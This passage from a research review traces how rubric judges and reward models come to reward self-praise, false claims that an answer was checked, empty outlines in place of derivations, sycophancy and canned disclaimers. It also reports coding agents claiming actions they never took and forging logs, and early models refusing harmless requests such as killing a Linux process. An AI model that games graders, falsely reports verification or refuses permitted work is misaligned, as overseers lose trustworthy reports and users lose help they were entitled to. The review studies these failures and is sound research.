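The most obvious contradiction between these findings disappears when doubt is distinguished from warnings. The reward models and judges that penalized hedges were penalizing doubt about facts, while the medical rubrics rewarded warnings about risk. One training process could do both, producing a model that states facts too confidently and still tells almost everyone to see a doctor.

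The distinction does not settle every case. InstructGPT's answer about the pumpkin expressed doubt about a fact, and its raters may have rewarded that. In the experiment by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, the reward model favored adding a suggestion to see a mental health professional, while the LLM judge usually preferred the answer without it. Both graders judged the same type of edit on the same topic, so neither the topic nor the type of edit can explain the disagreement.

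The grader's instructions seem to explain more. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the same pairs of medical answers to the same three judges, with and without a rubric. On 432 prompts, a majority of the judges picked a winner under both conditions. On 304 of these, they preferred the trained model's answer when they had the rubric and the original model's answer when they didn't. The opposite switch happened on only eight. Since the answers and judges stayed the same, the change in instructions must have caused nearly all of these reversals. But the judges compared whole answers, and disclaimers were only one of many things that training had changed.

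The suspicion about InstructGPT fits the same pattern. Its raters had instructions to value humility, while the judges that rejected hedged trivia answers were supposed to check only correctness. But the raters and judges also differed in many other ways, so comparing them gives much weaker evidence than the reversal on medical answers.

A direct test would start with answers on several topics, each known to be right or wrong, and make four versions of each: plain, with an expression of doubt, with a generic disclaimer, and with a warning specific to the question. The same raters, reward models and LLM judges would then score every version, with and without an instruction to value caution. None of the studies here combined these conditions, so the effect of such instructions on a single hedge or disclaimer can only be inferred from results about whole answers.

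## Training experiments on claims that the answer has been checked

A claim that the answer has been checked, such as "this answer meets all the requirements", could earn rubric points on any criterion, even one the answer fails, if the judge accepts the claim without looking for the required content. A disclaimer, by contrast, earns points only on criteria that require one.

### Full marks for a missing derivation

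The most detailed evidence comes from *OPD Before RL*, the October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues at Meta and New York University. They were looking for the best way to prepare a small model for rubric training. In both preparations they compared, a larger model called the teacher could see each question's rubric. In one, the teacher wrote complete answers and the small model learned to copy them. In the other, called on-policy distillation, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. For a question *x*, a rubric *r* and an answer *y*, distillation minimizes

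$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, r, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer written so far. Only the teacher's term includes *r*.

The researchers then gave both versions the same rubric training with GRPO on science questions. The judge, Qwen3-32B, returned true or false for each criterion without explanation. After 600 steps, the researchers searched the answers for words and phrases that claimed correctness or referred to the rubric. They regraded the matching answers with the same judge, this time telling it to give no credit for such claims alone.

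| After 600 steps | Copy-trained model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Original score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The copy-trained model had often learned to describe an answer instead of giving one, although the original scores suggested that both models had learned to answer science questions well. The copy-trained model wrote the physics answer in the first section, which got full marks with statements such as "the combinatorial count is first presented, followed by the partition function Z" in place of a derivation. The answer's claim to be at least 7,000 words long is almost certainly false, because 7,000 English words take roughly 9,000 tokens, and under the study's default settings the judge could read only 8,192.

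The high scores also weakened the training signal. For 41.2% of prompts, all eight of the copy-trained model's sampled answers got full rubric credit, so a real derivation could no longer score higher than a claimed one.

### How far to trust the regrading

The 75.2% is a rate of suspicious language, which is not the same as a rate of cheating. The keyword screen flags references to the rubric and statements about an answer's correctness, structure, length or numerical content. It would flag a sound derivation that ended with "this answer is complete", and it would miss an empty answer that made its claims in words not on the list.

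The fall in score is better evidence that claims had replaced content. The screen flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers and the rest kept their original scores, so the whole drop came from the flagged answers, which lost an average of 0.57 points. No answer on this benchmark can score above 1, so the flagged answers averaged at most 0.43 after regrading.

Some of that loss may come from stricter grading in general. The new instructions also required the judge to quote supporting text for every criterion about content, which could lower an honest answer's score too. The researchers could have measured this effect by regrading a sample of unflagged answers, but they regraded only the flagged ones. A further step removed credit when the quotation was missing, only a heading, or only a request for an answer. This step lowered the average by 0.018, so nearly all of the drop came from the judge's second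 verdicts.

For the distilled model, the regraded score adds little information beyond the flag rate. Only 1.7% of its answers were regraded, so even if all of them had dropped from full marks to zero, its average would have fallen by only 0.017.

A second test avoided this problem by applying stricter grading to every answer. The judge was GPT-4o-mini and the questions were new. The gap between the two preparations was much smaller:

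| Model size | Copy-trained | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.682 | 0.735 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.815 | 0.829 |

If the copy-trained model had stopped answering questions, a strict judge should have given it far less than 0.815. GPT-4o-mini may still have been too lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues found that it often credits criteria that stronger judges reject, and its instructions here allowed it to withdraw credit only when it was highly confident that claims had replaced content. The copy-trained model may also have made fewer empty claims on these questions than appeared in the training answers. Either way, 0.404 is a poor estimate of how good the copy-trained model was in general.

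The main result doesn't depend on that estimate. The regrading used the same judge and flagged answers and changed only the instructions, so the original instructions had allowed the judge to give a large amount of undeserved credit.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) also kept the image, question and answer fixed, and found that adding an ordinary plausible explanation shifted judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did. The controls suggest that the effect depends partly on support specific to the answer. "I have double-checked this" may therefore persuade a judge less than the physics answer did, because that answer named each step of the derivation it left out.

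### Did the teacher plant the phrases?

The teacher's instructions were to maximize its total score under the rubric without mentioning the rubric, points or scoring, which encouraged it to write for the judge. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the teacher's answers contained claims of compliance alongside real content. The model trained to copy these answers would have learned both, and rubric training would then have reinforced the claims whenever the judge accepted them as evidence.

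The wording fits this explanation. Criteria on the science questions use phrases such as "the response explicitly states" and "the response mentions", and the physics answer refers to itself in much the same way. A teacher that has just read a list of such criteria could easily start writing the same way.

Even a few planted phrases would matter, because GRPO can favor a phrase only if it appears in some of the sampled answers. If 2% of answers contained a claim of compliance when rubric training began, about 15% of groups of eight answers would include at least one such claim. If only one answer in 10,000 contained one, fewer than one group in a thousand would.

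The default penalty for moving away from the starting model was small (β = 0.001), so it would have done little to stop the policy from using the phrase once it had found it. Under the exponential formula from the theory section, raising a phrase's frequency from one answer in a million to every answer would incur a penalty of 0.001 × ln 1,000,000, or about 0.014 points of reward. GRPO's penalty has a somewhat different form, but one wrongly credited criterion would usually add far more reward than that.

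The researchers also tried a teacher that was told to write a complete answer using the rubric, without being told to maximize its score. The model trained to copy it developed a different trick. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote a plan for an answer, with lines such as "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation on SSDs", and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30.

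By step 896 of this run, 42.6% of answers had at least five bullet points that began with instructions like "Discuss" or "Provide". Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The bullet-point screen can also flag legitimate advice, since a good answer to a how-to question may consist of instructions.

The preparation seems to have influenced which shortcut the model learned, while the judge's leniency let both shortcuts earn reward. This is based on one run with each set of instructions. Counting claims of compliance in the teacher's original answers, or in those of a model trained on the rubric without the preparation, would test more directly whether the preparation introduced such claims.

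### Paying a known bonus for self-praise

In that study, nobody knew in advance how much the judge would pay for a claim. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set the payment themselves. Their system, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric, and the other only looks for a chosen feature. The policy receives

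$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + \alpha\, b$$

where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. In the main experiments α was 0.5, a very large premium on a scale where the rubric score runs from 0 to 1.

The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, in eight runs, four on medical questions from HealthBench and four on a set of instruction-following tasks. In each group of four, one run rewarded certain words, one rewarded good wishes and similar closing pleasantries, one rewarded self-praise, and one rewarded a fixed format. The medical run for certain words rewarded a "feel free" closer, so three of the eight runs rewarded closers and two rewarded self-praise.

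To determine when a feature's takeover began, the researchers tracked the average gap between total reward and rubric score, and the share of the highest-scoring answers that had the feature. Because the bonus is either 0.5 or nothing, the gap is half the share of answers that earn it. They counted the takeover as beginning when both measures, averaged over five steps, passed their thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and used the most common result.

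The odds ratio in the last column compares good and poor answers from the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a value below 1 means it was more common in poor answers.

| Rewarded feature | Task | Takeover step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good wishes or reassuring closers | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| "Feel free" closers | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| "Empower" and related words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
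| Fixed three-part format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Good wishes | Instructions | never | – |
| Fixed format | Medical | never | – |

On medical questions, both kinds of closer took over within 100 steps, while self-praise needed more than 450 steps on either task. The model could write self-praise in 95% of trials when asked directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues propose that features found in good answers spread sooner because ordinary training on the rubric already reinforces them. Self-praising answers earned the bonus but tended to lose rubric points. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from six runs. The two lowest ratios also belong to self-praise, so something else about self-praise could explain the delay.

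In the two runs that showed no effect, the researchers think the feature was too rare for the model to discover during training. Closing blessings, for example, are rare in formatting exercises. A judge can therefore have a large bias that doesn't affect the trained model in a run of that length.

Raising the bonus size α from 0.3 to 1.0 sped up both takeovers, but less than proportionally. "Feel free" took over at step 70 instead of step 133, and the fixed format at step 262 instead of step 316. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which dampens the effect of a larger bonus.

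Growth was rapid once it began, much as the law of motion in the theory section predicts. With α at 0.5, "feel free" rose from 20% of high-scoring answers at step 93 to 60% at step 111.

### What the self-praise cost

Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4. Training with a bonus for "feel free" raised it to 44.4, and a bonus for good wishes raised it to 43.2. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, well below the starting score. The self-praise bonus also produced the lowest score on a test of instruction following, 23.7, compared with 33.3 without a bonus.

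Under the reward formula, a model could have earned both rewards by writing the same good medical answer and adding a sentence of self-praise. One likely reason it didn't is that GRPO reinforces whole answers. Early answers with self-praise were worse than the others, so rewarding them may also have reinforced whatever made them worse.

The damage could easily have gone unnoticed on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5 after instruction-following training, against 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. After medical training, the self-praising model scored 8.5, against 10.6 for the model without the bonus. The researchers suspect that the judge sometimes gives higher scores for habits the model learned from the bonus.

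Because the researchers planted the bonus, CHERRL shows how a policy finds one but can't show that ordinary judges give one. If anything, the results from its ordinary rubric judge, Qwen3.5-27B, hint at the opposite, since self-praise was more common in answers that judge scored low. This is only an association, and those answers may have had other faults, but self-praise at least didn't keep the judge from giving them low scores. Two of the researchers also graded a sample of answers, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

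The planted bonuses also allowed a test of whether an auditing agent could date the change. The agent saw the questions, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the bonus separately. By comparing early and late answers, it dated when self-praise took over to step 482 on instructions and step 454 on medical questions, both within six steps of the reference. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps, flagged nothing in the medical run.

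### "All instructions are followed"

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in the work, the model began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", although nobody had deliberately added a reward for them. The team concluded that these statements misled the judge into giving high rewards. Researchers at Ant Group saw similar self-evaluation in their own training and built a filter against it.

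Meta's reward made claims that the answer had been checked especially valuable. An answer received a reward of 1 if the judge found that it met every criterion, and 0 otherwise. If an answer meets six of seven criteria, a claim that persuades the judge it also meets the seventh raises the reward from 0 to 1. If the reward were the fraction of criteria met, the same claim would add only one seventh.

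To counter this, the team added a criterion to every rubric asking whether the response was clean, "without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". A second new criterion asked whether the last sentence was complete. Under an all-or-nothing reward, an answer that fails either criterion gets no reward, so a claim of checking loses the whole reward if the judge recognizes it as an artifact. A brief "I have checked this answer" might still pass, because the criterion is aimed at verbose self-evaluation.

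He and colleagues say that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. Their evidence is qualitative. In one example, a teacher asks for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. Without the new criteria, the model annotated each joke with the requirements it met, then assured the teacher that about half of them discussed fruits and vegetables, when four of the five did. With the new criteria, the model gave only the jokes, without the false assurance, but all five mentioned fruit or vegetables, so the answer followed the instruction no better.

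The team also fine-tuned the judge on experts' verdicts for individual criteria. Its agreement with people, measured by F1 (a standard accuracy score), rose from 0.515 to 0.728. They also found the fine-tuned judge harder to fool. Asked for a party invitation with only five exclamation points, a model trained against the original judge wrote one with 14, added a claim that it had used five, and then rewrote the invitation several times. The model trained against the fine-tuned judge added no such claim, though its invitation still had ten.

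### Would people believe it?

LLM judges scored the answers in all three projects, so it is unclear from them whether human raters would have rewarded the same sentences. A direct test would show human raters the same answer with and without a false claim that it had been checked. The closest published studies examine related questions.

Some studies suggest that an empty claim to have checked an answer could persuade people. The crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues missed most of the errors in assertive answers, and "I have verified this" is a very assertive statement. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people reviewed a model's reasoning after researchers had inserted flaws. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was bad. Omissions were the hardest flaw to notice and did little to reduce trust. The study's statistical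 model put the odds of detecting a contradiction at about 3.5 times the odds of detecting an omission. The physics answer had an omission too, since it named the steps of a derivation but didn't show them.

However, a rater comparing two answers has an advantage over those participants. If one answer contains the derivation, the rater can much more easily notice that the other lacks it. The experience at Meta is also slight evidence that people don't simply accept claims of compliance. Training on people's item-by-item verdicts made the judge harder to fool, which would be surprising if those people had routinely accepted such claims themselves. But the annotators had to justify each verdict, and a rater in a hurry may be less careful.

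People ask for evidence they can inspect. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 77 chatbot users most often said that sources would make them confident enough to skip double-checking, followed by a view of the reasoning. Participants in a small study, *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), trusted an AI tool more when it had functions for viewing sources, double-checking and comparing results. One participant took the mere presence of these functions as a sign that the tool was designed to be reliable. A sentence claiming that the answer has been checked might also gain some trust, but the functions in this study worked, so the result doesn't show how people react to the claim alone.

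### Deployed models that report checks they never ran

False claims of checking also occur outside training experiments. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report, describes a case from inside the company. The model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. According to OpenAI's monitor, the model knew this was untrue. When someone challenged the result, the model found that the expected value had been entered into the script and had not come from the integral.

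OpenAI's later system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a test of how often models mislead users at the end of coding tasks. The test counts false reports of verification, completed actions, tool access and background work. OpenAI (2026) found that, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misled users about four times as often as Astra. The company chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out a standard prompt that discourages it, so the ratio is more useful than either rate for comparing the models. Because the test combines several kinds of false report, the ratio may not hold for claims of checking alone.

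To estimate how a new model will behave in ordinary use, OpenAI replays real conversations with the new model in place of the old one. OpenAI says it had tested this method on 20 kinds of bad behavior, including lying about tools. For ChatGPT, the method predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. That is a change by a factor of 1.4, which is smaller than the method's typical error against real traffic, a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations should cancel some of the error, but the predicted improvement is still uncertain.

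Researchers outside the company have documented similar behavior. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classified failures of coding agents and found 86 incidents in which an agent claimed an action or investigation without evidence that it had happened. In another 53, the agent forged evidence, such as terminal logs. One agent repeatedly said it had reversed an unauthorized change when it had not. These counts don't give the share of all coding sessions that go wrong this way.

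*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched models' answers for statements that a computer had run a calculation and returned a result, and flagged 26 answers. Two automated reviews and a full reading by two experts confirmed that ten were fabricated. The others included answers that hedged, stated an intention or worked the result out by hand. Since more than half of the flagged answers were not fabrications, the 75.2% in *OPD Before RL* should be treated as a count of phrases. A keyword search also misses fabrications in unexpected wording, so ten is a minimum.

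None of these cases shows how the model learned to make the claim. OpenAI attributes much of the misbehavior in coding to overeagerness to finish the task. A grader that accepts "verified" as proof would encourage such claims, but so would ordinary training text, where people who report a result often say they checked it.

Even a true claim that an answer has been checked can be weak evidence that the answer is right. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), agents wrote engineering simulations and tested them before submitting. One agent's program passed all of the agent's own tests but failed all six of the benchmark's checks. In 55% of the 249 failed submissions the researchers examined, the agent had both tested too few cases and relied on checks too general to confirm the numbers.

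A model asked to check its own answer may also overlook its mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each one. The models accepted their own mistakes more readily than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each mistake was. A model's claim that it checked an answer and found nothing wrong can therefore be true even when a different model would have been more likely to catch the error.

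## How developers noticed the phrases spreading in their own models

When a phrase earns reward, the average score in training rises, and developers can't tell from the score whether the answers improved or only gained an opening compliment. Developers have usually found stock phrases because someone read the highest-scoring answers, users complained, or staff felt that a model sounded wrong. Few developers then counted how often the phrase appeared, and even fewer traced it to the reward that caused it.

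### Reading the answers that scored too well

The Ant Group researchers who built a filter against self-evaluation noticed the problem by examining answers with suspiciously high scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on more than 10,000 rubrics to produce Rubicon. In the early stages, which covered only a few skills at a time, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and its reward spiked without any real improvement. The team sorted the saved answers with anomalously high rewards by what they had in common. The habits that stood out were praising the user's question and praising the answer itself.

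They then wrote a filter for both habits and used it in every later stage of training. An answer with either habit scored zero, however good the rest of it was. This filter changed the reward, whereas the keyword screen in *OPD Before RL* only measured claims of correctness after training.

Huang and colleagues call the filter deterministic, but it takes the form of a prompt for a language model. The prompt sets out these steps:

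1. Read the whole text and separate the main answer from any notes about it.
2. Isolate the first sentence, which ends at the first period, question mark, exclamation mark or line break.
3. Flag opening praise if that sentence is about the user's question and also praises or affirms it. The sample keywords include "great", "interesting", "important" and "worth exploring".
4. Flag self-evaluation if the text contains wording such as "this response is" followed by praise, a "Note:" that praises the answer's completeness, structure or sources, or a bold label that introduces similar praise.

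The prompt also gives examples:

| Sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "This is a great question." | Opening praise |
| "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field." | Allowed, because it praises the field and not the question |
| "The following content is a well-structured and comprehensive response." | Self-evaluation |
| "Physics is an objective science." | Allowed, because it describes physics and not the answer |

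The padded egg answer from the first section would score zero for "Great question!" alone. Without that opener, it might well pass. No rule covers its hedge, its disclaimer or "I hope this helps!" Its claim "I have double-checked this answer and it is accurate and complete" doesn't quite fit the listed patterns, so the result would depend on how loosely the language model applied them. An answer that opened with "Sure! Great question!" would also pass if the rule were applied literally, because its first sentence is "Sure!" The filter could also punish a legitimate answer, such as "This is a good question" in reply to someone who asks whether a question is worth including in a job interview.

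Huang and colleagues don't report how often either habit occurred before or after they added the filter. They say training became more stable and could run longer, without the reward spikes that had ruined earlier runs, but they give no figures for this either. Their benchmark results compare the finished model with the original Qwen model, so they can't isolate the filter's effect.

Reading only the top answers can also mislead. If 30% of all answers open with praise, about 30% of the top answers will too, even if praise doesn't affect the score. Detecting an effect would require comparing the top answers with ordinary ones, and the team doesn't report such a comparison.

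The reward in these runs came from rubrics, not directly from raters' votes, and it is unknown which criterion rewarded the compliments. Huang and colleagues consider creative and empathetic tasks especially vulnerable, and their rubric for such tasks scores how well an answer establishes "a genuine and empathetic connection" with the user. A judge could easily count a compliment toward that. But formulaic answers lose points under the same rubric, so a judge who applied all of it should have marked down a stock compliment.

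### Complaints, then a count

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most complete public account of a developer tracing a verbal habit to the reward that caused it. It explains why ChatGPT began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors, such as a "little goblin" in an answer about software. These metaphors differ from the stock phrases discussed so far, but they spread in much the same way.

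After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time. It doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how common either word was.

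A few months later, users and staff noticed even more mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's responses. This time OpenAI broke the count down by ChatGPT's optional personalities. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". By those figures, Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as responses without that setting.

The concentration narrowed OpenAI's search but didn't prove that a reward was the cause. The instructions for the Nerdy personality told the model to be playful and to treat the world as strange, which could produce some mentions of goblins without any training. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with creatures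 higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which creature answers scored higher. A dataset would count even if they scored only slightly higher, so the figure doesn't measure how often they won or by how much. The result is still unlikely to be luck. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favoring creature answers. If each dataset were a coin flip, 16 or more of the 21 would favor them only about 1.3% of the time.

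However, the answers weren't counterfactual pairs, which would have differed only in the word "goblin". An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the playfulness may have earned the higher score. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the answers. The distinction hardly matters for explaining how goblins spread, because training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer. It matters more for the fix, since a reward that favors playfulness in general could lead the model to overuse some other creature.

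OpenAI also had to explain why goblins appeared when users had not chosen the Nerdy personality, since the reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. In real networks, rewarding answers to one set of prompts can also change answers to others, although under the exponential formula from the theory section it would not. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the Nerdy instructions through training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both, so if the rate doubled with the instructions, it roughly doubled without them.

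The habit could then pass to later models through reused data. Rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. OpenAI used some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made mentions of goblins even more likely. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so someone had to read the results of even a simple word count.

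GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is consistent with reused data carrying the habit over. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the old reward may also have reinforced the habit directly. A training run that removed only the reused examples would help distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such run.

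In this case, OpenAI identified the source as its own reward for a style that users could select. It doesn't say whether a reward model or an LLM judge supplied the score. Nothing in its account suggests that raters or users preferred responses that mentioned goblins.

"Great question!" would be as easy to count as "goblin", but many complaints about ChatGPT's language never lead to a published count. AI Directory, a listing site, summarizes a report in *Wired* that some Chinese users find the chatbot's recurring Chinese catchphrases unnatural and overly flattering. These users' impressions suggest the problem isn't confined to English, but they don't show how common the phrases are or what rewarded them.

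### Boilerplate in the early assistants

Anthropic noticed canned advice in its models before ChatGPT existed. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

The researchers did not count these replies, but they examined the reward. They separated the policy's scores on ordinary requests for help from its scores on prompts that people had written to provoke harmful behavior. Scores on the harmful prompts were in the upper tail of the reward model's scores on its human comparison data, while scores on ordinary requests were in the normal range. They concluded that training had pushed too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness.

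The way Anthropic collected comparisons had made this likely. To explore how the models could fail, the company had asked crowdworkers to provoke them and then pick the *more harmful* of two answers. From the resulting data, the reward model could learn what to avoid, but little about what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. A flat "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score, and it is much easier to learn than a useful answer. This explains why canned replies in general did well, but it doesn't show that raters liked advice to seek therapy, since they may seldom have compared it with anything better.

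Later that year, Anthropic replaced people's judgments of harmlessness with those of a language model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), the model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the less harmful answer. Anthropic trained a reward model on 182,831 of these machine comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Policies trained against it for too long again produced boilerplate, this time adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their replies to most of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When someone asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy firmly rejected the idea and then reassured the user of their worth.

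Switching from human to machine labels for harmlessness did not get rid of the boilerplate. The principles may have encouraged it. Under one of them, a language model had to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and it could well pick the more comforting one. The researchers did not test this, and they judged both the boilerplate and their attempts to reduce it by reading samples.

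Anthropic's researchers had better evidence about evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". In earlier work, they had asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless answer, which they thought had probably produced a lot of data favoring evasion. For new tests, they told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the harmlessness rating of a policy trained on the older human comparisons fell late in its training. The researchers suspected that the policy was becoming more evasive, which the old comparisons rewarded but the new instructions penalized.

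The researchers measured the decline, but they only suspected that the policy was growing more evasive and did not report how often it evaded. Anthropic had also changed its supplier of crowdworkers, which could account for some of the differences from earlier tests. Still, the explanation resembles the one OpenAI's researchers gave for InstructGPT's hedging, since both groups blamed their own company's instructions.

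When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it listed overused phrases among the known limitations, such as the model repeating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The company blamed over-optimization and trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, which biased the training data.

A preference for length explains ChatGPT's wordiness better than it explains this sentence, because any other sentence would have added as much length. The phrase may have come partly from the supervised examples, which were conversations in which OpenAI's trainers played both the user and the assistant, sometimes with suggestions from a model. A few trainers who introduced the assistant as a language model would have been enough to start the phrase. OpenAI gave no figures and did not say which of the two causes mattered more.

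Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on preference training, gives a similar diagnosis for early chat models in general. In *Lecture 9*, he lists "As an AI language model" and "Certainly!" among the recurring signs of over-optimization, along with hedging and too many apologies. He traces them to biases in preference data that training amplified, though this is a practitioner's summary rather than a count. He puts more of the blame on developers for refusals like one in 2023, when a Llama 2 chat model would not explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process because it would not help anyone harm a living being. Lambert attributes such refusals to an overly cautious period of development rather than to the limits of the training method.

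### Apologies in Llama 3's training data

Meta found overused phrases in its training data before training on it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports excessive emojis and exclamation points in the data from early rounds, as well as an overly apologetic tone. Meta adjusted the proportion of examples containing phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize".

Most of that data came from models. For each prompt that Meta had collected from annotators, the latest model typically wrote between 10 and 30 answers, and a reward model picked the best one as a training example. Meta repeated this for six rounds, so a phrase that raised the reward model's score even slightly could become more common each time. In the theory section's example, picking the best of 16 answers raised a phrase with a premium of 0.49 from 2% of answers to about 4%. If each new model used the phrase as often as its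 training examples did, the phrase would appear in more than two thirds of answers after six rounds. The real increase would be slower because Meta mixed in data from other sources, but the same kind of loop spread the goblins.

In a second step, Meta kept an example as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it full marks. The two methods often disagreed, but either score was enough, so a phrase that raised one could survive the selection even if it lowered the other.

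Meta's report does not show whether either grader favored apologies, because it does not count the phrases or name a reward as their cause. The first chat models may simply have apologized a lot, and later ones may have copied them.

### A flattering update that passed its tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automatic tests of the model's behavior had generally looked good before the launch, and that people in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were thinking about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the company's release checks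 tested for it either, so the company trusted the positive numbers and launched the update.

The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It suspected that changes to memory and the use of fresher data also contributed. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it published no comparison of models trained with and without the button-based reward. Lambert guesses that reinforcement learning improves whichever objective is easiest to improve.

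The user trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward trained the model to earn. If flattery gets a few extra thumbs-up in training, it will also get a few in the trial, and the model will look popular. The company could have used the trial to detect a mistake in how the reward model learned from users, but not a problem with what users reward.

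Meta's experiment with hearts, described earlier, gives much firmer evidence than the GPT-4o case that users' reactions can train a verbal habit, because Han and colleagues varied the weight on hearts and counted the messages with "bye". OpenAI didn't count any phrase. "Great question!" may have become more common in the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI described a broader problem, including agreement that could do real harm. Openers and harmful agreement may not have increased together, since the two behaviors can vary separately inside a model.

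A test is more likely to expose the problem if it doesn't reward the same things as the grader. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. An LLM judge compared each prediction with the real reply and gave up to one point each for similar meaning and for including the same information. The team then tested the trained models without the judge, by measuring the probability each model assigned to the real replies and by having two people choose between the model's reply and the real one without knowing which was which.

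| Model | Final judge score (out of 2) | Average log-probability of real replies | Wins against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | not given | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Trained on the judge's score | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Same, with reasoning before each reply | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |

Training raised the judge's score steadily while the model got worse at the task. The version with the highest score was the furthest from how people talk. When Gandhi and colleagues read the replies, they found them wordy and overly accommodating, with unnecessary affirmations and irrelevant details. They did not count the affirmations, and people rejected the replies as a whole, so the rejections don't show how much anyone minded the affirmations.

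The judge's score was the only reward, apart from a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the judge clearly drove the change. The reason affirmations scored well is less clear. The judge was supposed to compare the content of each reply with that of a real one, and affirmations usually add no content. But a longer reply has more chances to include what the real one said, so affirmations may have become more common only because replies got longer.

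### Flagging unusual answers automatically

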